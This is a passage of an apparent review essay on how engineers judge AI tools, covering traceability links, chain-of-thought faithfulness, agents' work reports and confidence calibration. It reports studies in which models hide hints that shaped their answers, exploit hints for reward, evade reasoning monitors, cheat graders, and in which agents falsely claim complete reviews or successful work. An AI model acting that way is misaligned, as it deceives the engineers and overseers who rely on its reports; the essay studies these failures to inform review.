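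More practice with a tool doesn't seem to remove the need to manage trust in it. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) describes managing trust as a continuing part of engineers' jobs at both points in time when they were questioned. Some of the time they saved on writing code went into supervising and correcting it.

### How air traffic controllers learn a tool's weak spots

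UK air traffic controllers offer a useful contrast, although they are operators directing live traffic, not engineers reviewing a draft. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed two operations rooms and talked with 12 controllers about the tools they already had, including software that warns when aircraft may come too close. One controller said at least half of the potential conflicts one tool flagged "were never conflicts", and the skill was in weeding them out. Another thought a tool was "spot on" 90% of the time and had learned when to be cautious with it. Procter and Rouncefield describe this as knowing a tool's "trust contours", the situations in which it deserves more or less trust. Controllers also pass this knowledge on to each other.

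In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. Falcon looks for the best combined plan for an aircraft and all the others that affect it. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision, and for Falcon it also showed the planned routes.

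The controllers could work out what Hawk had done wrong when it treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it. The difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". But they couldn't understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. They appreciated Falcon's complete plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Falcon's method was more capable, but its fuller display was harder to read, which suggests that transparency may not improve as the tools do.

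The controllers also judged the agents by professional standards. An agent could be transparent and safe and still lose their trust if it directed traffic in a way a good controller wouldn't. Procter and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary and don't say how many controllers took part, so the comparison between the two agents is only suggestive.

Controllers find out within minutes whether a warning was real, and they see many warnings in a shift. Engineers mostly lack such quick, frequent feedback. A requirements engineer may wait months to learn that a diagram was wrong, if anybody traces the fault back to it. In Shah and colleagues' interviews, the nearest equivalent was one team's tagging of errors by type to find patterns in the tool's behavior. This was sensible, but the tags could mislead as soon as the supplier changed the model. Engineers therefore depend more than controllers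 do on what the tool shows them during review.

### Which complaints would better models remove?

Both interview studies from 2025 concern tools that newer ones have since overtaken, so some of the complaints are probably out of date. A current model should be able to tell a power grid's load balancer from a network's and handle the number-format conversions that gave some of the chip designers trouble. Silent omissions like the missing pause are probably rarer too. But a model can use an industry's vocabulary correctly and still lack its judgment. The models that Wu and colleagues tested in 2026 described car hazards fluently but rated them badly.

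Other complaints have little to do with how capable the model is. No model can supply a wiring convention that only one team knows and has never written down, or the correct waiting time for a medical alert when the requirements don't give one. A better model will choose a more plausible time, but the engineer will still need to know that the model chose it. Source links, visible metaprompts and version history depend on the software around the model, so engineers will get them only if a supplier builds them. The energy engineer who couldn't explain a diagram to outsiders would have had the same difficulty even if the diagram had been perfect.

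## Can a tool explain an output, and does the explanation match how the output was made?

Most of the features those engineers asked for already exist in research tools. Ordinary software can produce some of them, such as source links and logs, by recording what happened while the tool ran. Others, such as written reasons, come from the language model and can be wrong in the same ways as the draft they explain. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. A faithful explanation of a bad draft leads the engineer to the mistake, while an unfaithful one can make the draft look sound.

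### Following a link to its source

In *AI as Consumer and Participant*, Ji (2026) examines a braking requirement from the specification of SysML v2, the newest version of the language. It requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 10 meters and includes a comment that the road is poor. Ji asked the language model Claude to derive a brake-system requirement from it, and Claude specified a minimum deceleration of 38.6 m/s².

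Suppose a tool links that figure to the parent requirement. The engineer can then find the speed and distance there and redo the calculation. Stopping from speed v over distance d at a constant rate takes a deceleration of v²/2d. For 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and 10 m, that is 27.8²/20 = 38.6 m/s², so the figure follows from its source. It is also about 3.9 times the acceleration of gravity, more than tires can deliver on any road, and Claude's answer warned that it was physically impossible. The link lets the engineer confirm that the tool derived the figure correctly from the requirement, but not that the requirement made sense.

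The same model also contains a "satisfy" link from the vehicle to the braking requirement, which represents the claim that the vehicle meets it. The model has no brake system, test result or calculation to support that claim. As Ji points out, the link type has no place to record how the vehicle meets the requirement or under what conditions. A reviewer who only checks that every requirement has a satisfy link would count the braking requirement as done.

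Adding a citation might not help much. In Ji's sketch of what a fuller record could contain, the 10 meters is an unverified design target from the braking regulation ECE R13-H, under dry-road test conditions. If the tool displayed only the regulation's name, the link would lead to a real document on the right subject, but a dry-road test can't justify a limit for a poor road. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "legitimacy laundering", in which a retrieved document gives authority to a conclusion that the cited passage doesn't justify. They recommend showing the exact passage and separating evidence from inference. An engineer who saw "dry road" beside "the road is poor" would have a fair chance of noticing the conflict.

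A link's reliability also depends on how the tool creates it. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a pipeline that breaks old requirements documents into small statements, generates artifacts from them, and stores each artifact with the identifier of its source statement. The software assigns the identifier, so the model can't invent a citation. If a tool instead gives the model the whole document and prompts it to cite its sources, the model generates the links too. *ProMoTA* (2026) similarly distinguishes links that a language model infers afterward from links that software maintains throughout development. Even a link recorded by software only proves that the model received the source statement, which it may still have misread.

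Accuracy also varies with what the links connect. In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), a dedicated AI agent writes links while other agents build the system model. Its links for the 18 transitions between system states exactly matched an expert's with all three language models tested. Links from requirements to the concepts in them scored 0.53 to 0.72, where 1 means that every link is right and none is missing.

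### What the tool left out, assumed or rejected

Once links exist, a short program can list every requirement without one. This is probably the easiest protection against omissions like the missing pause in the medical diagram, but the list is only as accurate as the links. In *Model-Driven Discipline*, at least 98% of requirements had a link in the architecture parts of the model, compared with 67% in the behavior part for two of the three language models. The agent had linked the transitions but not the requirements about variables, constants and states. About a third of the behavior requirements would therefore have appeared on the list, whether or not the model covered them.

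The list also can't show that a requirement is only partly covered. For example, a requirement might say that the controller must warn the driver and limit the speed if a pedal sensor fails. A single arrow for the warning takes the requirement off the list, even if nothing in the diagram limits the speed.

*LLM-Assisted Semantic Alignment and Integration in Collaborative Model-Based Systems Engineering* (2025) has the language model itself check coverage and report the result, to prevent silent omissions. This seems a poor use of a language model, because ordinary software can easily compare two lists of identifiers, and the engineer would have to trust that the model had actually done the comparison it reported.

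Stated assumptions help when the sources leave something out. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) studies models that draft class diagrams, which show the kinds of things in a system and how they relate. In one source text, a project uses requirements as input and produces a system. The model's reasoning included "So let's assume the project creates the requirements as well?" The model then specified a relationship, with exact quantities, that the text didn't justify. If the tool had labeled that relationship as an assumption in the diagram, the engineer could have rejected it in seconds.

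But a list of assumptions includes only those the model wrote down. Another text in the same study stated that tables consist of rows and columns, but the model's reasoning covered tables, rows and cells but not columns. The model wrote down no assumption about columns, so a tool could not have listed one.

Single values need a similar label. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026) mentions that MARTE, an extension of an older modeling language, can mark a value as required, estimated, calculated or measured. The marks are optional, and SysML v2 has no built-in way to express uncertainty. If the 10 meters had been marked "estimated", the safety engineer would have learned more from that mark than from the satisfy link.

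Even without AI, engineers rarely record the alternatives they rejected. *Models as Governed Interfaces* cites research at Airbus that found the reasons for decisions scattered across meetings, emails and people's memories, and absent from the model itself. An AI tool can write such a record with little effort, and the record can be stored as comments inside the SysML model. For the brake controller's fault tree, the record might include an entry that the tool rejected an OR gate "because the sensors are on separate circuits". An engineer can check the wiring diagram to see whether the sensors are on separate circuits. But the record can't show that the tool ever considered an OR gate, since a language model can produce a plausible rejected option after it has finished the tree.

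### Feature attributions and tool logs

A feature attribution suits engineering tools that predict a number instead of writing text. It divides the prediction among the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts that a bracket will survive 80,000 load cycles, when the average bracket in its data survives 120,000. The attribution might subtract 30,000 cycles for a thin wall and 15,000 for a hole near the edge, and add 5,000 for a good alloy. If it had subtracted 25,000 cycles for the supplier's postal code, the engineer would have reason to distrust the prediction.

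The shares describe how the model calculated its output, which may not match how the metal behaves. If all the thick brackets in the data came from one careful foundry, the share given to wall thickness may include the benefits of good casting, and an engineer who thickened the wall would gain less than that share implied. The shares also depend on the baseline, here the average bracket. A factor left out of the model's inputs, such as exposure to salt water, gets no share however much it matters.

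For AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, the closest equivalent is a log of tool calls. Each entry records an action, such as opening a file, running a program or sending a query, and its result. Al-Refai and colleagues count such traces as part of transparency, along with changes to an agent's memory, and they want explanations to provide testable evidence rather than rationalize the outcome. An engineer can use a complete log to confirm that the agent opened revision D of a drawing, or that a test ran and failed. But a log can be incomplete, as the unlogged model call in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* showed.

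A log can't show how the model interpreted the material it opened. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, planted defects in sets of files and asked agents to review them. When an agent's tool results included every line needed to identify a defect, the agent reported it 83.2% of the time. When any of those lines were missing, the agent reported the defect 1.8% of the time. So a log can prove that a review was inadequate, but an agent may still miss about one defect in six when the log shows that it retrieved every line it needed.

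### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model's written reasons may not match how it produced its answer, though engineers tend to read them as they would a colleague's account of reaching a conclusion. The model generates both the answer and the reasons through the same large numerical calculation, and nothing in that calculation ensures that the reasons mention everything that influenced the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it. Reasoning models first write a long passage of working, called a chain of thought, which can affect the answer, but parts of the prompt can also affect the answer without appearing in the working.

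Researchers test whether a model's explanation matches how it produced its answer by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In an early version from 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased prompts by, for instance, attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted toward the bias, but their explanations gave other reasons and never mentioned it.

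Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the method to two reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in questions from standard academic tests. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. Anthropic's researchers also trained models in settings where a hint was a way to cheat for reward. The models learned to use the hints more but mentioned them in under 2% of cases.

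Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's training predicted the rate better than its size did. When a hint invited the model to agree with a suggested answer, the model acknowledged the hint 53.9% of the time. An engineer gives this kind of hint by writing "we expect this to come out at level B" above a request for a safety rating. The tool may then return B with a paragraph about controllability, and the engineer may take it as independent confirmation.

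Young also searched the working and the final answer in each output for keywords acknowledging the hint. These appeared in about 87.5% of the working passages but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young infers that the models recognize the hint's influence and then suppress it, which seems too strong, since a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. Either way, an engineer whose tool displays only the final answer will not see most of these acknowledgments.

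These percentages are rough, since three methods of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions are also unlike fault trees. *Tracing Hallucinations* is closer to engineering work and describes a simpler mismatch, where an element planned in the model's reasoning is missing from the finished diagram. An engineer who read the plan and skimmed the diagram could easily believe the element was there.

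Other work from 2026 suggests that newer models have the same problem. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who measured a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. Their predictions of whether the model would use a hint, based on that activity alone, were as accurate as those of another language model that had read all the reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing any hint while using it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, to see whether each written step is necessary for the answer and sufficient to produce it. It also cites a study in which altering a step no longer affected the answer once the model was 70 to 85% of the way through its reasoning, so the last part of a long explanation may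 contribute little to the answer.

OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade systems that monitor their written reasoning, largely in tests that instructed them to do so. This counts against treating a tool's written reasoning as a reliable record of how it produced an output, even though few engineers will give a drafting tool such an instruction.

### Agents' reports on their own work

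After working for an hour, an agent usually writes a short report of the files it read, the changes it made and the tests that passed. Because the report describes events, anyone with the log can check it, but the report is largely meant to save people from reading the log.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real software projects with the agents' logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports, and three or more in 13.10%. They also classified 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated the agent's success and 13.3% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check.

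Many of the agents had done real work. One passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy in production, but its check described the previous version. A third tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real service and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. In each case the check was real but didn't cover what the agent reported. A safety analyst would have the same problem if an agent checked a fault tree against an outdated wiring diagram and reported the tree as checked.

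Smyth and colleagues measured whether an agent had looked at the files it was asked to review, which is a narrower question and easier to verify. They gave 12 models five review tasks, including a security audit and a release check, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped the review. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it had appeared in the agent's tool results. Even by that low standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed in its final report that the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap.

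| Model | Runs that read from every file | Incomplete runs: falsely claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: did not disclose the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
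| All 12 models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs where it had read from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was unfinished. Requiring agents to share the work with subordinate agents increased the number of files read but didn't make them more honest in reporting incomplete reviews.

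Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because smaller sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. Agents therefore probably overclaim less on short jobs, but a full hazard analysis is a long one. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that training rewards the appearance of a finished task, since a grader who sees only a convincing summary can't tell whether the work is finished.

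AI companies now measure the behavior and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, describes one test from the card for Claude Fable 5. Each model had to summarize a coding session in which tests failed and features were missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

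The 4.6% figure and the 73.6% in the table both concern Fable 5, and they most likely differ so much because the tests measure different things. In Anthropic's test, the failures appeared in the session, and the model had to report them. In the review tasks, nothing had visibly failed, and the agent had to notice that it had never opened some of the files. An engineer could therefore reasonably trust Fable 5 more when it reports a failed test than when it reports a complete review, although a claim that a review is complete matters more in a hazard analysis.

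Newer models haven't clearly solved this problem. According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to assert things it knew to be false. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models in a few days of tentative tests. In some of the cases where it did cheat, it described its solution with numbers slightly different from those in its code, and peralice at first mistook the grader's alarms for false positives. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed a case of an agent falsely denying something it had done.

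A laboratory's honesty score may also depend on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The system card gives little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

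Software can compare reports with logs. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim for the kinds of error they had catalogued. It caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. The same model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims in the same material. Engineering tools could include a similar check, but it would need a catalogue of the errors that agents make with requirements and fault trees, and it would still miss about one false claim in eight.

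### When an unfaithful reason is good enough

A sensible reply to the faithfulness studies is that a reason can justify an output without having caused it. Engineers accept a proof or a calculation because its steps are correct, however its author came up with the idea. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be very informative to someone monitoring a model even when it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation.

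Anyone who works out v²/2d will get the same deceleration of 38.6 m/s², whether Claude recalled the formula, copied a similar problem or did something nobody could describe. The engineer can also check the AND gate above the two pedal sensors against the wiring, whatever led the model to draw it.

Even if each step is true, the steps must together establish the conclusion. Suppose the tool justifies the AND gate by saying that the sensors come from different suppliers and sit in separate housings. The engineer confirms both facts, but the sensors could still share a connector. To catch this, the engineer has to know what a sufficient argument requires. An argument for independence requires a search for every shared cause, and the tool's two true statements might discourage that search.

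The reply is weakest for judgments. When a model rates a braking situation as hard to control "because the driver has little time to react", the engineer can't look up whether the time is short enough to justify the rating. The engineer can only make the judgment again, preferably before reading the model's version. If the model actually chose the rating because the prompt mentioned the expected level, the stated reason leaves out the fact that would have led the engineer to discount it.

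One way to make an explanation match how the output was made is to have the stated steps produce the output. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. The model's reasons for writing that program remain unknown. The method suits calculations such as stopping distances and failure rates, but not questions that nobody can turn into a program.

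Checkable steps also justify trust only in the output they explain. An engineer who reads 50 explanations may conclude that the tool always looks for shared power supplies before it draws an AND gate. If those explanations don't reflect how the tool works, that conclusion may be wrong for the next fault tree, and a developer who relies on them to fix the tool may fix the wrong thing.

The reply doesn't help with a work report such as "All tests passed." That statement contains no reasoning to follow, and it is useful to the engineer only if it is true. To find out, someone has to compare it with the log or run the tests again.

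## How can a tool convey its limits and its uncertainty?

If an engineer can't be sure that a tool's stated reasons are the real ones, it helps to know how often the tool is wrong. A tool can convey this in two ways. A capability statement covers the tool as a whole and lists the tasks, inputs and versions tested, along with the results. A confidence figure applies to one output, such as the AND gate above the two pedal sensors. An engineer needs both, because a tool with a good record can still produce a bad fault tree, and a confidence of 95% means little if nobody has tested the tool on fault trees.

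### Reading a test score

prostep ivip's *Framework for AI-enabled Collaborative Engineering* (2026), a white paper from an industry association, contains much of what a capability statement needs. It describes an assistant that drafts SysML diagrams inside a commercial modeling program. The project team gave 14 language models short written descriptions, with 18 to 28 tasks for each type of diagram, and software compared the results with reference diagrams. The models' average F1 scores ranged from 62% to 79%.

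F1 combines precision (P), the share of the tool's elements that match the reference, and recall (R), the share of the reference's elements that the tool drew. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when both are high. prostep ivip calculated F1 separately for the boxes and for the lines between them, then averaged the two scores. A diagram that the software couldn't read scored zero.

Suppose a reference diagram has 12 elements. A draft with eight of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, which gives an F1 of 0.80. A draft with all 12 and six invented ones also scores 0.80. A reviewer can see and delete the six invented elements in the second draft, but the first draft does not show which four are missing. A safety engineer should therefore ask for precision and recall separately.

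An engineer can reasonably infer from an F1 score of 79% that drafts will often need correction, and that the model is a better choice than one that scores 62%. The score doesn't mean that 79% of the diagrams are right, because every diagram in the test could contain an error and the average could still be 79%. F1 also gives a minor label the same weight as the line from the pedal sensor to the brake controller.

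The white paper reports that the models' strengths varied by type of diagram and that behavior diagrams remained difficult, but its results table has only one overall score per model. Scores for each type would be rough anyway, because there were only 18 tasks. One unreadable diagram can lower a model's average by more than five points, while the ten best models were within two points of one another.

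These results date from mid-2025. Newer models have since overtaken those in the table and probably draw better diagrams, but a capability statement shouldn't assume that they do. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested five generations of models from each of OpenAI and Anthropic on finding defects in requirements, and found uneven progress between generations. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the issues experts had identified, with a false-flag rate of 11%. These two figures are more useful to a reviewer than a single F1 score, because they show that the tool misses about half the defects.

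A tool's accuracy depends on its inputs as well as its version. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six leading models on questions about a set of financial documents. Claude Fable 5 answered 89.4% correctly when given only the relevant documents, and 77.9% when given the full folder, which included irrelevant material. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85.2% to 67.5%. A supplier who tests a tool on only the relevant requirements may overstate how well it will work on a real project folder.

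For the brake tool, a good capability statement might read: "Model version 4.2. We tested it on 80 fault trees for electrical hardware, each with a wiring diagram. It found 91% of the causes in the experts' trees, and 6% of its boxes were wrong. We have not tested it without a wiring diagram." The last sentence would have given the engineer a reason to look for a shared connector.

### Calibration and its arithmetic

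Confidence calibration is the agreement between the confidence a tool states and how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs to which it gives a confidence of 90% are right. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort outputs into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share that were right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

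ECE = sum over all groups of (outputs in group ÷ all outputs) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a tool gives 200 outputs a confidence of 90%, and 150 of them are right. It gives another 100 outputs a confidence of 60%, and 60 are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.75 − 0.90| = 0.15 for the first group and zero for the second. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each group, which is 200/300 × 0.15 + 100/300 × 0 = 0.10.

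The average hides the fact that all of the error comes from the outputs at 90%, which an engineer is most likely to accept without much checking. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, make this criticism of ECE after testing models for detecting defects and vulnerabilities in code. They point out that ECE weights all predictions equally, although people mostly act on the confident ones, and that the result depends on how researchers group the predictions.

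Confidence also has to discriminate, meaning that correct outputs should get higher figures than wrong ones. A low ECE doesn't guarantee this. The tool in the example was correct 210 times out of 300. If it had given every output a confidence of 70%, its ECE would have been zero, but the figure would not have helped anyone find the 90 wrong outputs. Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The tool in the example scores only 0.58.

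### Hedges, probabilities, repetition and blanks

The simplest signal of uncertainty is a verbal hedge, such as "the sensors are probably independent". It reads naturally, but nobody can compare "probably" with a record of results until someone decides how often claims with that hedge should be right. A number such as "95%" solves that problem, but a language model generates it in the same way as the rest of its text, so it may be no more than a plausible thing to write.

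Token probabilities come from the model's calculation instead of its prose. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software could display that the model gave "AND" 97% and "OR" 2%. These percentages measure how likely the model rated each word given the preceding text, not whether AND is the correct gate. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), a higher probability predicted that the model's answer was right when reasoning was off, but that it was wrong when reasoning was on, even though the model's weights were the same.

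Software can also run the same task several times and count how often the results agree. This catches errors that vary from run to run. But *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* reports that reasoning makes two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. If the brake tool ran ten times without the wiring diagram, it would probably produce an AND gate every time.

Using different models is only a partial remedy. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models predict whether they would solve each of 100 programming tasks. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

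Comparisons of these signals have not shown that one is clearly best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement between samples correlated most strongly with correctness, though only modestly (0.31), while stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to keep. Neither was reliable enough on its own to decide when the model should decline to answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that which signal is better can depend on how they are compared, even when the answers are identical.

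A tool abstains when it leaves a blank or declines to answer. The medical tool that chose its own waiting time for an alert could have abstained. Models often guess instead, and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The current version of its test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

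Claude Fable 5.2 leads that test, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, which implies that it answered about 12% incorrectly. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the 21% it didn't get right. For one version of Gemini 4, that share was 4%. But a model can achieve a low share by seldom answering, and the third-lowest, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. An engineer would want to know both how often a tool abstains and how much it gets right.

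A tool can base abstention on a separate predictor instead of the model's own judgment. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) describes one that estimates whether a coding agent's next action will succeed. If the estimate is too low, the agent has to plan again, and after a set number of attempts it stops and returns a low-confidence flag.

### How well calibrated are current models?

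Suppliers publish little about how well calibrated their models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 report included calibration curves, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) found no calibration metrics in the later reports it lists, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

Independent tests of calibration on short tasks have given fairly encouraging results. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the median expected calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models available in June 2026 were overconfident, one of them by 29 percentage points. However, the average confidence of GPT-5.6 Sol in July was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

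Good calibration on one task doesn't guarantee it on another. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when GPT-6 Sol looked for hallucinations in text, its errors were most common at its highest confidence level. Models also differ on the same task. In a chart-reading quiz by Sánchez, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated an average confidence of 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time, whereas Fable 5 stated 89.3% and was right 97.1% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models and found more overconfidence on hard tasks, with underconfidence on the easiest. If engineering tools follow the same pattern, they will be most overconfident on hard tasks, where their work most needs review.

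Calibration was much worse on long coding tasks. Kaddour and colleagues had each model review finished patches written by an agent built on the same model. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the true rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30.

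A standard statistical correction, which rescales the confidence figures to fit known results, reduced it to 0.01. Rescaling doesn't change how the patches rank against each other, so the AUROC for GPT-5.2-Codex would stay at 0.58. An engineer would get an accurate overall success rate but almost no help in finding the bad patches.

*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for mechanical design. The study had four models write code for 13 mechanical parts, such as flanges and brackets, and measured each part with a CAD program's geometry engine. When the models had one attempt and no feedback, their stated confidence averaged 0.97, but only 64% of the parts met the specification. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.32. In 22 of 156 attempts, the model reported a finished part that looked valid but was wrong, which the paper calls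 a silent failure.

They then had software measure each version of the part and return the dimensions, without indicating whether they were right. The model couldn't report completion until it had received measurements of its final version. The ECE fell to 0.09 and silent failures to five in 156.

The rule about when the model could report completion seems to have been essential. When the models received the same measurements under a looser rule, they failed silently 14 times, compared with five under the strict rule. That difference could be chance, but the share of completion reports that were correct also rose from 68% to 96% under the strict rule, which is much harder to dismiss as chance.

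The rule didn't fix everything. Qwen3.7-Max still reported a confidence of about 1.0 whether its part was right or wrong. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing with a hole 15 mm deep instead of 30 mm. It noted this in its final message but still reported the part as done, with a confidence of 0.60. An engineer would have caught the error by reading the message, but not from a dashboard that showed only "done".

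The study is small, and two tasks accounted for 19 of the 31 silent failures across all the arrangements tested. One was a bracket whose specification could be read two ways. Without that task, silent failures still fell from 16 to two in 144 attempts. The models weren't the strongest of late 2026, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. The results support designing tools to measure the part before stating any confidence, and to show the engineer the measurements.

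### Deciding which outputs to review

In selective prediction, a tool keeps the outputs whose confidence is above a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of outputs it keeps, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

If an engineer accepts all 300 outputs from the earlier example, the error rate is 90/300, or 30%. If the engineer accepts only the outputs at 90% confidence, coverage is 67% and selective risk is 50/200, or 25%. The engineer then has to review the other 100 outputs by hand, and the error rate among the accepted ones falls by only five percentage points. This tool's confidence is nearly useless for deciding what to review, even though its ECE is only 0.10.

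The CAD models did much better once they had to measure first. They reported completion on 81% of attempts, and 4.0% of those reports were wrong. Rodrigues and colleagues also tried a separate checking agent, which approved 57% of attempts, and 4.5% of those approvals were wrong. The agent withheld approval from 11 correct parts, so engineers would have had more parts to review without a lower error rate among the approved ones.

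Better calibration doesn't necessarily improve this division. Rathnasuriya and Yang applied three standard corrections to the confidence of seven code models. The corrections often improved calibration scores but didn't consistently help the models separate predictions to accept from those to refer. The models were small and older, but the results fit the GPT-5.2-Codex case.

A company could ignore the tool's confidence and rely on its own record with the tool. If the tool has made no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, uses this rule to show how much evidence a low error rate requires. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 trials without an error support an upper limit of about 1%. Thirty error-free trials support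 a limit of only about 10%, and a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000. One error in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

According to Tan, guarantees of this kind hold only if the trials come from the same kind of task as the future work, someone knows the right answers, and the tool stays the same version. A team that completes 12 fault trees a year would need 25 years to collect 300, and the supplier would replace the model long before that. Counting the boxes in each tree as separate trials would be faster but wrong, because one missing wiring diagram can cause errors in many boxes at once.

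If the tool abstains, only the outputs it keeps count toward the 300. At a coverage of 81%, the team would need about 370 tasks. The rule works much better for frequent, similar jobs, such as checking the format of requirements, than for hazard analyses. It is a separate question whether such a record can justify accepting outputs without review.

### Learning to read a misleading signal

Perhaps poor calibration matters less if people learn to correct for it. An engineer who notices that a tool is usually right about 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can discount that figure. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people recruited online. Each participant saw a one-second animation of colored dots, followed by an AI's answer about which color had the most and its confidence in that answer. The participant judged whether the AI was right, then immediately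 found out. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well over the 50 trials only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its confidence signal differed between them. In the reversed group, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Confidence signal | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
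|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

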